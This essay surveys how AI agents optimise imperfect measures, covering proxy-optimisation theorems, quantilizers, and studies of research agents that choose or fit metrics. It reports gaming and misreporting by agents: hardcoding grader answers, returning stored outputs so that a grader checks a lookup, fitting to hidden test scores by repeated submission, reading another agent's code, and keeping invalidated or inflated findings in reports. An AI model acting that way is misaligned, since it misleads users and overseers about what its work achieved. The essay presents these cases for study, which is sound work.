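*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how bad the outcome can get when a robot optimises a measure that includes only some of the things a person values. In the model, these things all compete for the same resources.

Suppose the help desk has 100 hours a week to divide between answering tickets and fixing the faults that cause them, and 20 of those hours are unused at the start. Each doubling of the hours spent on either task adds one point of value, but the agent's measure includes only the value from answering tickets.

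| Hours answering | Hours fixing | Value of answering (the measure) | Value of fixing | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 36 | 64 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 92 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 6.6 | −3.3 | 3.3 |

The agent first uses the spare hours, so total value rises along with the measure. It then takes hours from fixing faults. By the last row, this has barely raised the measure and has lowered total value by 3.3 points. Each further tenfold cut in fixing time lowers total value by another 3.3 points, without limit.

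The theorem applies to any measure that increases with each thing it includes and omits at least one thing the person values. Complete optimisation of such a measure eventually pushes total value below any given level. This requires that the person always prefers more of each thing, that all the things depend on the same limited resources, and that a sufficiently large change in any direction is either impossible or bad. At least one omitted thing must also be able to fall far enough to bring total value below any given level. If neglecting faults could lower total value by at most three points, for example, total value would stop falling.

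The theorem is about the end point, so it doesn't predict how soon the decline starts. In the table, optimisation helps until the hours are evenly split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated content recommender whose designers valued advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimising a measure made from any two of the four eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

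### When the agent picks its own measure

An agent that chooses its own measure has a reason to choose one that is easy to raise. At the help desk, it would count closed tickets rather than solved problems. The same thing can happen within a single measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that optimisation against a model's score tends to exploit the cases where the score and the real task differ, because extra points are easiest to gain there.

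An agent's blind spots can also affect both its work and the measure it chooses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback, in cases where the version with feedback should have been better. When the small model Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it picked the right version 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro. But a stronger judge doesn't always help. On revisions by Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Pro was right 54.6% of the time and Gemini-3-Flash itself 54.4%, so both missed much the same problems.

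The agent may also change its measure after seeing the results. Suppose it made no real difference to the help desk but tracked 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An agent that reports only its best measure will therefore report a success about two times in three. Real help-desk measures such as reply times and closures often improve together, so the true figure would usually be lower. A stricter standard of 0.25% for each measure limits the chance of any false success to 5%, but makes small real improvements harder to detect. The agent could instead choose a measure from one week's results and test it on the next week's.

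Developers can also stop the agent from changing the measure. The improvement loop in *Regimes* (2026) can change the system's behaviour but not the diagnostic categories used to assess it, because otherwise it could "move its own goalposts". This keeps comparisons fair, but it does not correct a measure that was wrong from the start.

### Models that revise their work against a score

The best-known early experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had each model act as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay and gave feedback, and the author then rewrote it, five times in all. People with a background in the humanities also graded the essays, using the same rubric.

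With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay in isolation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge and the human graders was statistically significant only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, which suggests that both were misled by the shared history. GPT-4 also gave scores that were too high, but the human graders' scores rose for its later drafts.

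More recent experiments still find problems when the only feedback comes from a model. In *FinLFQA* (2025), revising long answers to financial questions using a model's own feedback made them worse for every model tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) studied models that convert pictures of tables into structured text, where a program can check the result. The model judging the outputs gave the same score to between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs, so its scores often couldn't be used to choose between them. Even when a revision was accepted only if it won by a clear margin, no margin improved on the first output in both datasets.

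Hu and Tang (2026) provide better evidence about what happens over many rounds, because they registered their main study in advance and checked the results on 600 separate questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of a model's rewrites improved on the instruction it was already using. When the loop chose rewrites using the same 16 questions each time, its final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

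These gaps mostly mean that the loops' measured gains were too high, which is less serious than making the system worse. Hu and Tang saw the system get worse in some exploratory runs, but this didn't recur in the registered study. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Statistical tests lose their guaranteed error rate here because the loop picks the best of several rewrites before testing and reuses the questions.

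More test questions won't help if the judge can't observe what matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly change a product and measured the effect with simulated users the agent couldn't access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. When the agent judged its own work, it accepted every change, and later changes undid 19% of its best result.

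Park and Choi then tried a strong separate judge, which could read the full product text, every change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a different task, where the product itself showed whether it worked, the same judge made no false acceptances. This was a small pilot with one agent, but it supports the explanation that the judge could assess the text well enough and failed because the text didn't contain the users' reactions. A help-desk judge that reads only transcripts would have the same problem, since a transcript may end before the customer tries to log in.

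Better instructions for the judge may not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six attempts to calibrate a judge of code quality against expert labels for 54 repositories. Tighter definitions, caps on scores and extra checking steps did not raise agreement past the level where it had stalled. Only making the judge write its reasons before its score did so, and this raised exact agreement by 9.3 points, to only 51.85%.

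*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, warns that a revision loop can improve one quality, such as speed, while an unmeasured one gets worse. The review also found no study of revision towards a quality target that gave the comparison method the same computing budget, so some of the reported gains may come from making more attempts.

### The case for imperfect measures

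Many imperfect measures work well under moderate optimisation. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a single rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On a task of sorting questions by type, 75% to 100% of first rewrites were real improvements. The two theorems are compatible with this, because one covers disagreements that optimisation may never reach and the other covers optimisation taken to its limit.

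This argument works well for a manager who uses satisfaction scores to choose among five staff-written templates, but it is weaker for an agent that can write 10,000 templates overnight. In the example with the bug, 100 templates was a good place to stop, but the agent could not have learned that from the scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that the quality of the signal that replaces human judgement limits what a loop can achieve. The signal's average quality can be a poor guide to that limit, since the satisfaction survey in the example was perfectly accurate for 999 templates in 1,000.

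Evidence from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found regular patterns in how learned rewards fail under optimisation, but warned that the patterns might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward. They thought the models of 2022 weren't powerful enough to do this. Current models are far more capable, so the reassuring results from that period deserve less weight.

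### Limiting how far the agent optimises

A quantilizer deliberately limits how far it optimises a measure. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains it. The agent starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the replies experienced staff would write, and ranks them by the measure. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1.

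A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected hidden harm can be at most 1/q times as high. Suppose one staff reply in 10,000 leaks private data and costs the company £50,000, an average of £5 per reply. A 0.1-quantilizer raises this average to £50 at most. An agent that maximises the measure might find that the leaking reply scores best and send it every time, costing £50,000 per reply. Picking the best of ten samples has the same tenfold limit, which is why small searches were fairly safe in the example with the bug.

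The limit weakens as choices accumulate. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes three choices in a row, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. The limit also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If staff often leak data, a system limited to ten times their average harm could still do a lot of damage.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how much better an action can be than the measure indicates. Without that limit, large hidden gains in the staff's replies could offset large hidden losses, and a quantilizer might drop the gains and keep the losses, so only exact imitation of the staff has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. They did better than full optimisation in all three, but clearly beat imitation in only one and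 did somewhat worse than it in the other two. Quantilizers also have a practical drawback. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that sampling many outputs from a language model gives little optimisation for the computation it takes, so using a bigger model is probably more competitive.

Another way to keep behaviour close to a trusted baseline is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become:

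Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀(a) is the baseline's probability of action a, and π(a) is the trained model's. The penalty keeps behaviour similar on average but doesn't cap the change in any one action's probability. Raising that probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the penalty, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer's ordinary departure from the baseline comes to about 2.3. If the action does £1 million of damage, the expected damage rises from £1 to £10,000, compared with at most £10 for the quantilizer.

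Training will make such a change only if the measure overrates the action by enough to outweigh the penalty. The method is therefore reasonable when errors in the measure are never very large. It is not enough when the errors are heavy-tailed, according to a result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

Early stopping is simpler. The developer checks the work at intervals with a more trustworthy measure and keeps the best version. If the checks are accurate and include the starting version, the result can't be worse than that version. But the checks cost money, and in the rubric experiments they required a much more expensive grader. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A help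 desk could telephone 64 customers instead of a thousand, but it would miss a small decline.

The checks also need to cover what the routine score misses. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a program can raise its time-limited score at every step while its true score falls. For example, it might start by solving 20 problems, all too slowly to count, and end up solving only 10, all within the limit. Its recorded score would rise from 0 to 10 while its true score fell from 20 to 10. An occasional check with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

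Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is for the agent to hold everything outside the measure constant, so that every gain on the measure is a real gain. At the help desk this would mean using only the 20 spare hours, but in general someone has to know what to hold constant. The second is for people to update the measure as conditions change, so that it always covers what matters most. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how often people update the measure, but it makes progress somewhat slower and takes a good deal of human attention.

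An agent can also stay uncertain among several measures and rank possible work by its lowest score on any of them, much as the inverse reward design robot avoided lava. If the measures share a scale and the intent is some weighted average of them, work that scores at least 7 on every measure is worth at least 7. This approach usually means giving up work that scores very well on one measure but poorly on another. It also doesn't protect against faults that all the measures share. In the help desk's first week with the agent, reply times, closures and satisfaction scores all improved, so the agent would have scored well on all three even though it solved 100 fewer problems.

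## What research agents do when they choose their own measures

Scientific research is a demanding test of whether agents can choose good measures, because deciding what to measure is part of the job. To find out whether a teaching method works, for example, a researcher must decide whether to measure exam marks, attendance or what pupils remember a year later. Developers have now built agents that carry out whole studies, from hypothesis to written paper, and several groups have examined the choices these agents make. But in the best-known successes of automated research, people chose the measure beforehand.

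### What is left to decide when people supply the metric

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and ranks the new versions with task-specific tests. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, point out that this design assumes a human expert has already worked out what to measure.

In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. A person writes the instructions, and a fixed file contains the code for data preparation and evaluation. The agent edits only the training program, about 630 lines of code. After each change, it trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the new model predicts unseen text better.

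The agent decides which changes to try, in what order, and how to interpret the ones that fail. It can alter the model's structure, the training algorithm or almost anything else in its file. It doesn't decide which text to test on, how long a trial lasts or what counts as an improvement.

People have real choices to make even when the objective looks simple. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, had Claude improve a file-compression program over ten rounds. Smith required the decompressed files to match the originals exactly and limited each step to 300 seconds. The metric was the total compressed size of all the test files divided by their total original size, but Smith also considered averaging the separate ratios for each file. Suppose the test files are a 150 MB video and a 1 MB text, and the agent has written two programs:

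| Program | Total compressed size ÷ total original size | Average of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the video by 10% and the text not at all | 90.1% | 95% |
| Shrinks the text by 80% and the video not at all | 99.5% | 60% |

Lower is better, so the two metrics rank different programs first. Someone short of disk space would want the first program, and someone who stores mostly small text files would want the second. An agent that receives only one of the numbers has no reason to consider the difference.

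### AutoResearchEval

In 70 of the 100 tasks in AutoResearchEval, nothing in the agent's environment measures its progress. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built the tasks from published papers. For these 70, the agent receives a summary of what researchers believed and what they had left unresolved, such as whether land surface temperature is a valid stand-in for air temperature in studies of cities, but not the paper's findings. The other 30 tasks come with a score to raise.

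Eight combinations of a language model and its surrounding software each attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

Experts studied complete runs and drew up a list of 45 kinds of failure. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then looked for these failures in the code, logs, data and report from every run. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, its agreement with the experts' labels was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, reached 0.53.

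The judge found metric misalignment, the choice of a metric that doesn't reflect the true research objective, in 68.1% of runs. The rate varied little across the eight set-ups, from 64% to 74%, while the rate of invented results ranged from 3% to 36%. Opus 4.8 was among the models that invented the fewest results, but its metrics were misaligned almost as often as any other model's.

Circular validation, which means testing an idea in a way that guarantees the outcome, appeared in 69.0% of runs. An agent can easily do this when it invents its own data. One agent simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.9 for cooperatives and 0.72 for private buyers. The agent acknowledged in its own review that its assumptions had created the gap the simulation found between them.

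In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and left it uncorrected. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling demand beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had learned so little that it explained less than 8% of the variation in demand, and the agent noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% at the start of the abstract.

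### Checking the 68.1% figure

An agent's metric can differ from the one in the published paper and still be a sensible way to answer the question. In the appendix's example of metric misalignment, the hidden answer was a prediction error, but the agent measured how the adoption of digital technology varied with size among small British firms. Its conclusion got no credit for matching the paper. A second agent, running on a different model, also studied adoption when given this task, so the question may well have suggested that approach. The prompt required agents to use the paper's own quantity but didn't include the paper, though some agents found their source papers online.

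It is hard to tell how many of the 545 runs flagged for misaligned metrics are like this. Fei and colleagues say they judged open-ended tasks on the rigour and consistency of the agent's work, not on agreement with the published answer. But the judge was told to record the target quantity beside the agent's, and its instructions described a mismatch between the two as a frequent failure. The published counts also combine open-ended tasks with tasks that supplied a score. The flagged share of the 560 open-ended runs could therefore be anywhere from 54% (305 runs), if all 240 runs with a supplied score were flagged, to 97%, if none were.

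The judge also normally had to report at least three planning problems per run, and had to try again if it reported too few. Metric misalignment is one of only six kinds of planning failure on its list. The experts' labels agreed with 85% of the failures the judge flagged in the 50 shared runs, which is some evidence that it wasn't padding its reports to meet the minimum. But Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each kind of failure, so the error in the 68.1% is unknown.

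Some of the agents' measures were poor on any reading of the question, and this was clear even without the hidden answer. One agent compared two programs for detecting objects in images. The programs scored 0.015 and 0.15 on a scale where a usable program needs well over 0.5. The agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement and called the relative comparison the robust finding, but this ratio hid that both programs had failed.

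A fairer test of metric choice would accept several good answers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, BLADE, which compares an agent's choice of variables, data transformations and statistical models with decisions that experts consider defensible. Agents' analyses often ran without errors but covered few of the experts' combinations of decisions.

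The 82.5% figure depends less on the hidden answer, because the agent's own review contains the evidence. The prompt probably raised the figure, though, because it required agents to append a review naming the weakest point in their argument. It didn't require them to fix that point, only to hedge the conclusion honestly if the evidence was weak. Most human researchers could also name a weak point in a finished paper. The worrying runs are those like the forecasting study, where the weakness invalidates the main finding.

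### Metrics chosen by their place in a list

A list of metrics offers a cleaner test, because its order doesn't indicate which metric is best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that can produce a scientific paper without human help, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to sort sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

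The order in which the task description listed the metrics affected which one a system used. The systems also sometimes replaced a metric the user had specified. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems picked metrics to make their results look better. An arbitrary choice may do little harm when the available metrics mostly agree, but something other than the objective still determined it.

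The systems chose test data in a similar way. When they had to pick four of 20 datasets, they tended to pick either the first few on the list or the easier ones, where earlier methods had scored well. They didn't favour the datasets on which their own methods did best.

They did distort their results at a later stage. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score that favoured good results on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak. The effect is the same as when an agent tracks 20 measures and reports only the best one. These systems date from 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to order, but a better model won't remove this bias if developers keep giving the selection step access to the test results.

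### Fitting the grader

An agent without a supplied score can make its work look successful by choosing what to measure. If the score is supplied, the remaining easy gains come from reward hacking, which Fei and colleagues found on the AutoResearchEval tasks that came with a score. One task asked agents to learn from examples how to solve certain equations, but the accompanying notes happened to state the exact solution to one of them. One agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error was almost zero.

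Another agent had to search for an arrangement that reduces errors in a quantum computer. Its program included a real search, but the search ran only with a setting that the grader never turned on. Without that setting, the program returned a stored answer, so the grader was testing a lookup instead of a search. The agent had probably found the stored answer with a real search in an earlier session, so the answer may still have been good.

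The judge found grader-fitting or leaked test data in 81 runs. Even if all 81 were among the 240 runs with a supplied score, they would make up only about a third of those runs. The two sets of tasks also cover different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a metric to an open-ended task.

An agent with a supplied metric still has to decide where to spend its effort. One task averaged an agent's scores on six problems. By its fourth attempt, the agent was far behind on one problem, scoring −12.1, and had correctly identified this as the main obstacle. After another failed attempt to fix it, the agent turned to a problem where it was already ahead and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, whereas reducing the large deficit by a tenth would have added 0.20.

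### Two agents with the same metric

Askarbekuly and colleagues gave two agents the same instructions and an exploitable metric. The task came from an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. Given an imperfect transcript of a recording, a program has to identify the verses, divide the transcript between them, and reject recordings that aren't recitation. The metric adds up the error rates for these three jobs, so a program that rejects everything scores 2.

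Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to write special cases for the errors that remained. Codex carried on for 16 to 30 experiments and hardcoded the answers to particular recordings. Its three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. The instructions didn't forbid hardcoding, and the error reports printed the correct verses after every mistake.

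In a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the 258 recordings for a final test. They also removed the answers from the error reports, told both agents about the hidden recordings, and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs no longer contained hardcoded verse numbers.

| Average error over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
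| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, hidden recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex had a higher total error on the hidden recordings because of one mistake. It accepted one of the only two recordings that weren't recitation, which added 0.5 to the error for that run. Codex was more accurate than Claude Code on the other two jobs, which surprised the researchers. It had again kept lowering its score on the visible recordings long after Claude Code stopped, but this did no harm because memorised answers were no longer useful.

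Three runs per agent on one task don't establish a lasting difference between Claude Code and Codex. The researchers also changed four things between the studies and can't tell which change stopped the hardcoding. Still, the best program had an error of 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built program it has since replaced in the app, although the older program was not designed for this metric.

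### A metric that the agent never questioned

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran agents for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations. One agent worked on a system that sorts millions of books into groups, subgroups and still smaller subgroups. Its main metric was

0.5 × L₁ + 0.3 × L₂ + 0.2 × L₃

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarity between books in the same group at each level. The agent discovered that it could raise this number simply by allowing more groups. The deepest groups shrank until they held a single book each, which is no help to a customer looking for something similar.

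The team limited the number of levels, reported further measures of genre and group size, and explained in the instructions why each one mattered. These steps helped, but the agent still had a single number to maximise. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, it never met all three criteria for usable groups at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that no amount of tuning would have met them all, because the criteria conflict. A person designed a separate processing step to deal with the conflict.

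The agent never suggested that the metric was wrong or the targets unrealistic. But it could change only the model and its training, so it had no way to act on doubts about the evaluation. Its silence would be stronger evidence of a blind spot if the team had asked for its opinion.

An agent on the other system noticed a problem that its metric didn't cover. The metric was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommendations. While working on something unrelated, the agent found that the system could recommend only about 17% of books, those that customers had bought together with others. It built a fallback that used the text about each book, which extended recommendations to nearly the whole catalogue. Nobody had asked for the fallback, and it did not raise the metric. Chandran and colleagues believe the agent would have missed the problem if its instructions hadn't included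 statistics about the data.

In the Quran study, Claude Code and Codex also each noticed that the official answer people had given them for one recording was probably wrong, and both declined to fit their programs to it. The researchers checked and corrected the answer. Agents can evidently notice some faults in a measure when the relevant data is in front of them, but the damage from one-book groups shows up only when somebody tries to browse them.

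### Work that a program can check

Automated research is most convincing where something other than the agent's judgement decides whether a result is correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives AlphaEvolve and formal proof as examples. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, could pass their grader only by producing a valid proof.

People still have to decide whether a statement is worth proving and whether its formal version means what they intended. Physical experiments have a similar limit. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned the measurements it used to identify them and count them as successes.

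Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The research group Epoch AI reported results consistent with this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

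For written research, the choice of measure can change which system looks better. Another benchmark in the survey, SurveyBench, scores AI-written literature surveys on 20 topics. One score rates content, and another depends on whether a language model can answer questions about the topic from the survey's text. A system called DeepResearch beat LLM×MapReduce-V2 on content, by 4.42 to 4.20 out of 5, but lost on topic-specific questions, by 1.97 to 3.19 out of 10. An agent choosing between these measures would need to know what the reader wants the survey for, which it can't learn from either score.

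### Remedies tried in practice

The simplest remedy is to stop the agent from changing the measure. The original autoresearch relied on instructions for this. At Amazon, the agents could see the evaluator's output but couldn't edit its code. This kept them from rewriting the score, but one still filled its hierarchy with one-book groups. The scoring program in the first Quran study was also read-only, but Codex memorised the answers.

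Hidden test data makes memorised answers useless if the agent can't reach it, but it doesn't correct a bad metric. In AutoResearchEval, one agent submitted its work to the scoring service 128 times, trying different settings and keeping those that scored best on the hidden data. It never saw the answers, but it used the scores to fit its work to them. During the second Quran study, a Codex run read a competing agent's unfinished program through a shared version history. The researchers discarded the affected runs and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project without test data.

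Fixing the metric before any results arrive prevents an agent from choosing whichever number turns out best. The AutoResearchEval prompt similarly required agents to state in advance what result would prove their hypothesis wrong. One agent proposed that research combining three particular technologies was still an emerging field. It said it would abandon this claim only if more than half of the papers already combined all three and the field showed signs of maturity. It then found that about 0.67% of the papers did so. The agent had set a test in advance that its hypothesis couldn't fail, so someone else needs to check that failure is possible.

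A person could do this when approving the metric, and would probably do it well, since models in RubricBench judged far better with human criteria than with their own. But approval can become a formality. As part of the experiment, Smith quickly reviewed each of the agent's plans and accepted them all unchanged, and later thought that intervening would have helped a few times. At Amazon, a person caught the misuse of the metric by inspecting results between runs, which takes more time but doesn't require anyone to foresee the problem. None of these studies compared runs with and without human approval of the metric, so the benefit of approval is unmeasured.

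Outside reviewers can examine the method afterwards, but they need more than the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in automated research. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Reviewers often lack this material. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

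Fei and colleagues suggest that software could also block a report if the result is described as uninterpretable in the report's own review, until the agent changes the result or the claim. This would have stopped the forecasting paper with the 22.4% improvement. It wouldn't help when an agent never considers a second hypothesis or a better metric, because the agent's files would contain no trace of the omission for the software to detect.

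## Whether understanding an objective is enough to choose the right measure

An agent that picks a poor measure today might simply not be clever enough yet. The case for expecting better models to solve the problem runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable system understands what people mean when they give it an objective.
2. Anyone who understands what a person means also knows what would count as success.
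3. A capable system can therefore supply the right measure.

Capable systems already understand much of what people mean. In SWE-Interact, the best agents' plans covered most of the simulated user's goal. But the conclusion also depends on conditions that the argument leaves out: a right measure must exist, and a system that knows it must use it. If people are going to rely on the result, somebody must also be able to tell whether the system used the right measure.

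### What an end consists in

David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, people's desires supply their ends, and reasoning only works out how to achieve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, the modern idea that being rational means taking whatever steps one's ends require, with no further test of the ends themselves, goes back to Hume.

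That rule doesn't help an agent judge whether a target is a good one. Suppose an agent has to close 95% of tickets and discovers that it can do so only by closing some without solving them. It can follow the rule either by closing them or by dropping the target, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, taking the means and abandoning the end satisfy the rule equally well.

The rule also applies only when the end is definite enough to have means. The encyclopedia gives the example of people who want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends but aren't clear what either requires. Until they work that out, they can't look for the best means, or even for means that are good enough. The objective "Make our help desk better" is indefinite in the same way.

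Aristotle seems to anticipate Hume when he remarks that people deliberate about what is "toward the end" and not about the end itself, as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, instead reinterprets the remark. Some things are toward an end because they cause it, as a drug relieves pain, and others because they are part of what achieving it consists in. Wiggins gives an interesting holiday as an example of a vague end. Someone who wants one can easily find out how to reach places, but will find it harder to settle what would count as an interesting holiday that they could actually take.

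The distinction affects how an agent should treat a measure. A short wait for a reply might be a cause of good support, because customers who hear back quickly don't give up, or it might be part of good support, because waiting is unpleasant in itself. The ticket system records the same two-minute wait in both cases. If a short wait is only a cause, the agent's quick replies were worth nothing to the 350 customers whose tickets it closed unsolved. If it is part of good support, those customers got a little of what the desk is meant to provide.

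Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specifying an end as a kind of reasoning distinct from applying a rule and from finding means. Roughly, a narrower end specifies a broader one if whatever achieves the narrower end also achieves the broader one, and if the details it adds about who, when or how are relevant to the broader end. This resembles the KAOS condition that subgoals must entail their goal. "Close 95% of tickets" doesn't specify "better", because an agent can do it while making the desk worse. "Solve more customers' problems, with nobody waiting longer than now" seems to meet the conditions.

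So some measures are plain mistakes, and a system that understands the objective should be able to reject them, but several others may pass. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the dissertation in which Richardson first developed the theory, addresses how anyone avoids specifying an end arbitrarily when other, perhaps conflicting, ends bear on how best to specify it. Richardson's answer draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and relies on how well a specification fits with the person's other ends. For the head of support, those might include keeping good staff and staying within a budget, neither of which appears in the five words the agent received.

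The dispute between Hume and his critics weakens the optimistic argument less than one might expect. If Hume is right, the best measure depends on facts about the user's desires, which a system can learn. If Wiggins is right about Aristotle, specifying an end is "an intellectual problem, among other things", and a system that is good at intellectual problems might be good at this one too. A machine could specify ends well on either view, though both leave open how many good answers there are.

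### When several measures are equally faithful

Suppose the agent finds two ways to run the desk. One would solve 850 problems a week with a typical wait of two days, and the other would solve 750 with a typical wait of four hours. Staff previously solved 700 a week with a typical wait of more than two days, so either plan counts as "better". The head of support has never thought about how many unsolved problems a shorter wait is worth.

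A follower of Hume could say that the answer is still a fact, namely what she would want if she knew the consequences and thought about them calmly. The encyclopedia describes how philosophers "launder" desires in this way by removing those that rest on false beliefs. This would help with many of the agent's choices. For example, she might think she wants quick replies only because she believes they come with solutions, and a good model could predict that she'd change her mind.

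But calm and well-informed people can still prefer either plan. She might prefer the fast plan if she first reads messages from customers who waited, and the thorough plan if she first reads messages from those who never got an answer. If she ends up knowing the same facts either way, the agent has no further fact about her to discover. Removing more of her desires until only one answer is left would require a standard other than what she wants, which, according to the encyclopedia, means leaving Hume's framework.

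Someone still has to choose, because the desk can run only one plan. If the agent chooses without telling anyone, a later audit will find no mistake, since its measure is as faithful to the objective as the alternative. But the agent will have decided how long customers wait, and the company may not have meant to hand over that decision. A better model could predict each plan's effects more accurately and explain them more clearly to the head of support, but the objective still wouldn't determine which plan she should choose.

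This matters little when the stakes are small. People often let a travel agent or a waiter choose for them, and are content with any of several sensible results. A user who asks an AI agent to use its own judgement is delegating in the same way. The agent needs to distinguish choices the user has delegated from choices the user hasn't noticed. Models can be trained to notice more of the unnoticed ones, and the experiments on clarifying questions are a start, although every question in them had an answer that the user already knew.

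The philosopher Sasha Mudd worries about people who get used to leaving such choices to machines. In a commentary on *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, Downes (2026) describes how Mudd's October essay in Aeon contrasts Hume with Immanuel Kant, who held that people can use reason to determine which of their goals are rational. Mudd argues that treating intelligence as optimisation fits Hume's picture and leaves people as passive clients of machines. They might lose confidence in the older practice of "asking what ends deserve our allegiance in the first place".

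Downes praises the account of the two philosophers but disagrees with the conclusion, and thinks Mudd should have discussed Hume's moral sense. The omission weakens the contrast, because people who feel approval and disapproval of their own goals are already doing some of the questioning that Mudd credits to Kant. This objection does not answer the worry about habit, which would apply even if every measure an agent proposed were perfectly faithful. That worry is a prediction about people, and there is little evidence for it. Ram and colleagues warned that users may come to see a system's proposals as their own wishes, but nobody has followed such users long enough to find out whether they stop questioning their goals.

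### The machine that knows and doesn't care

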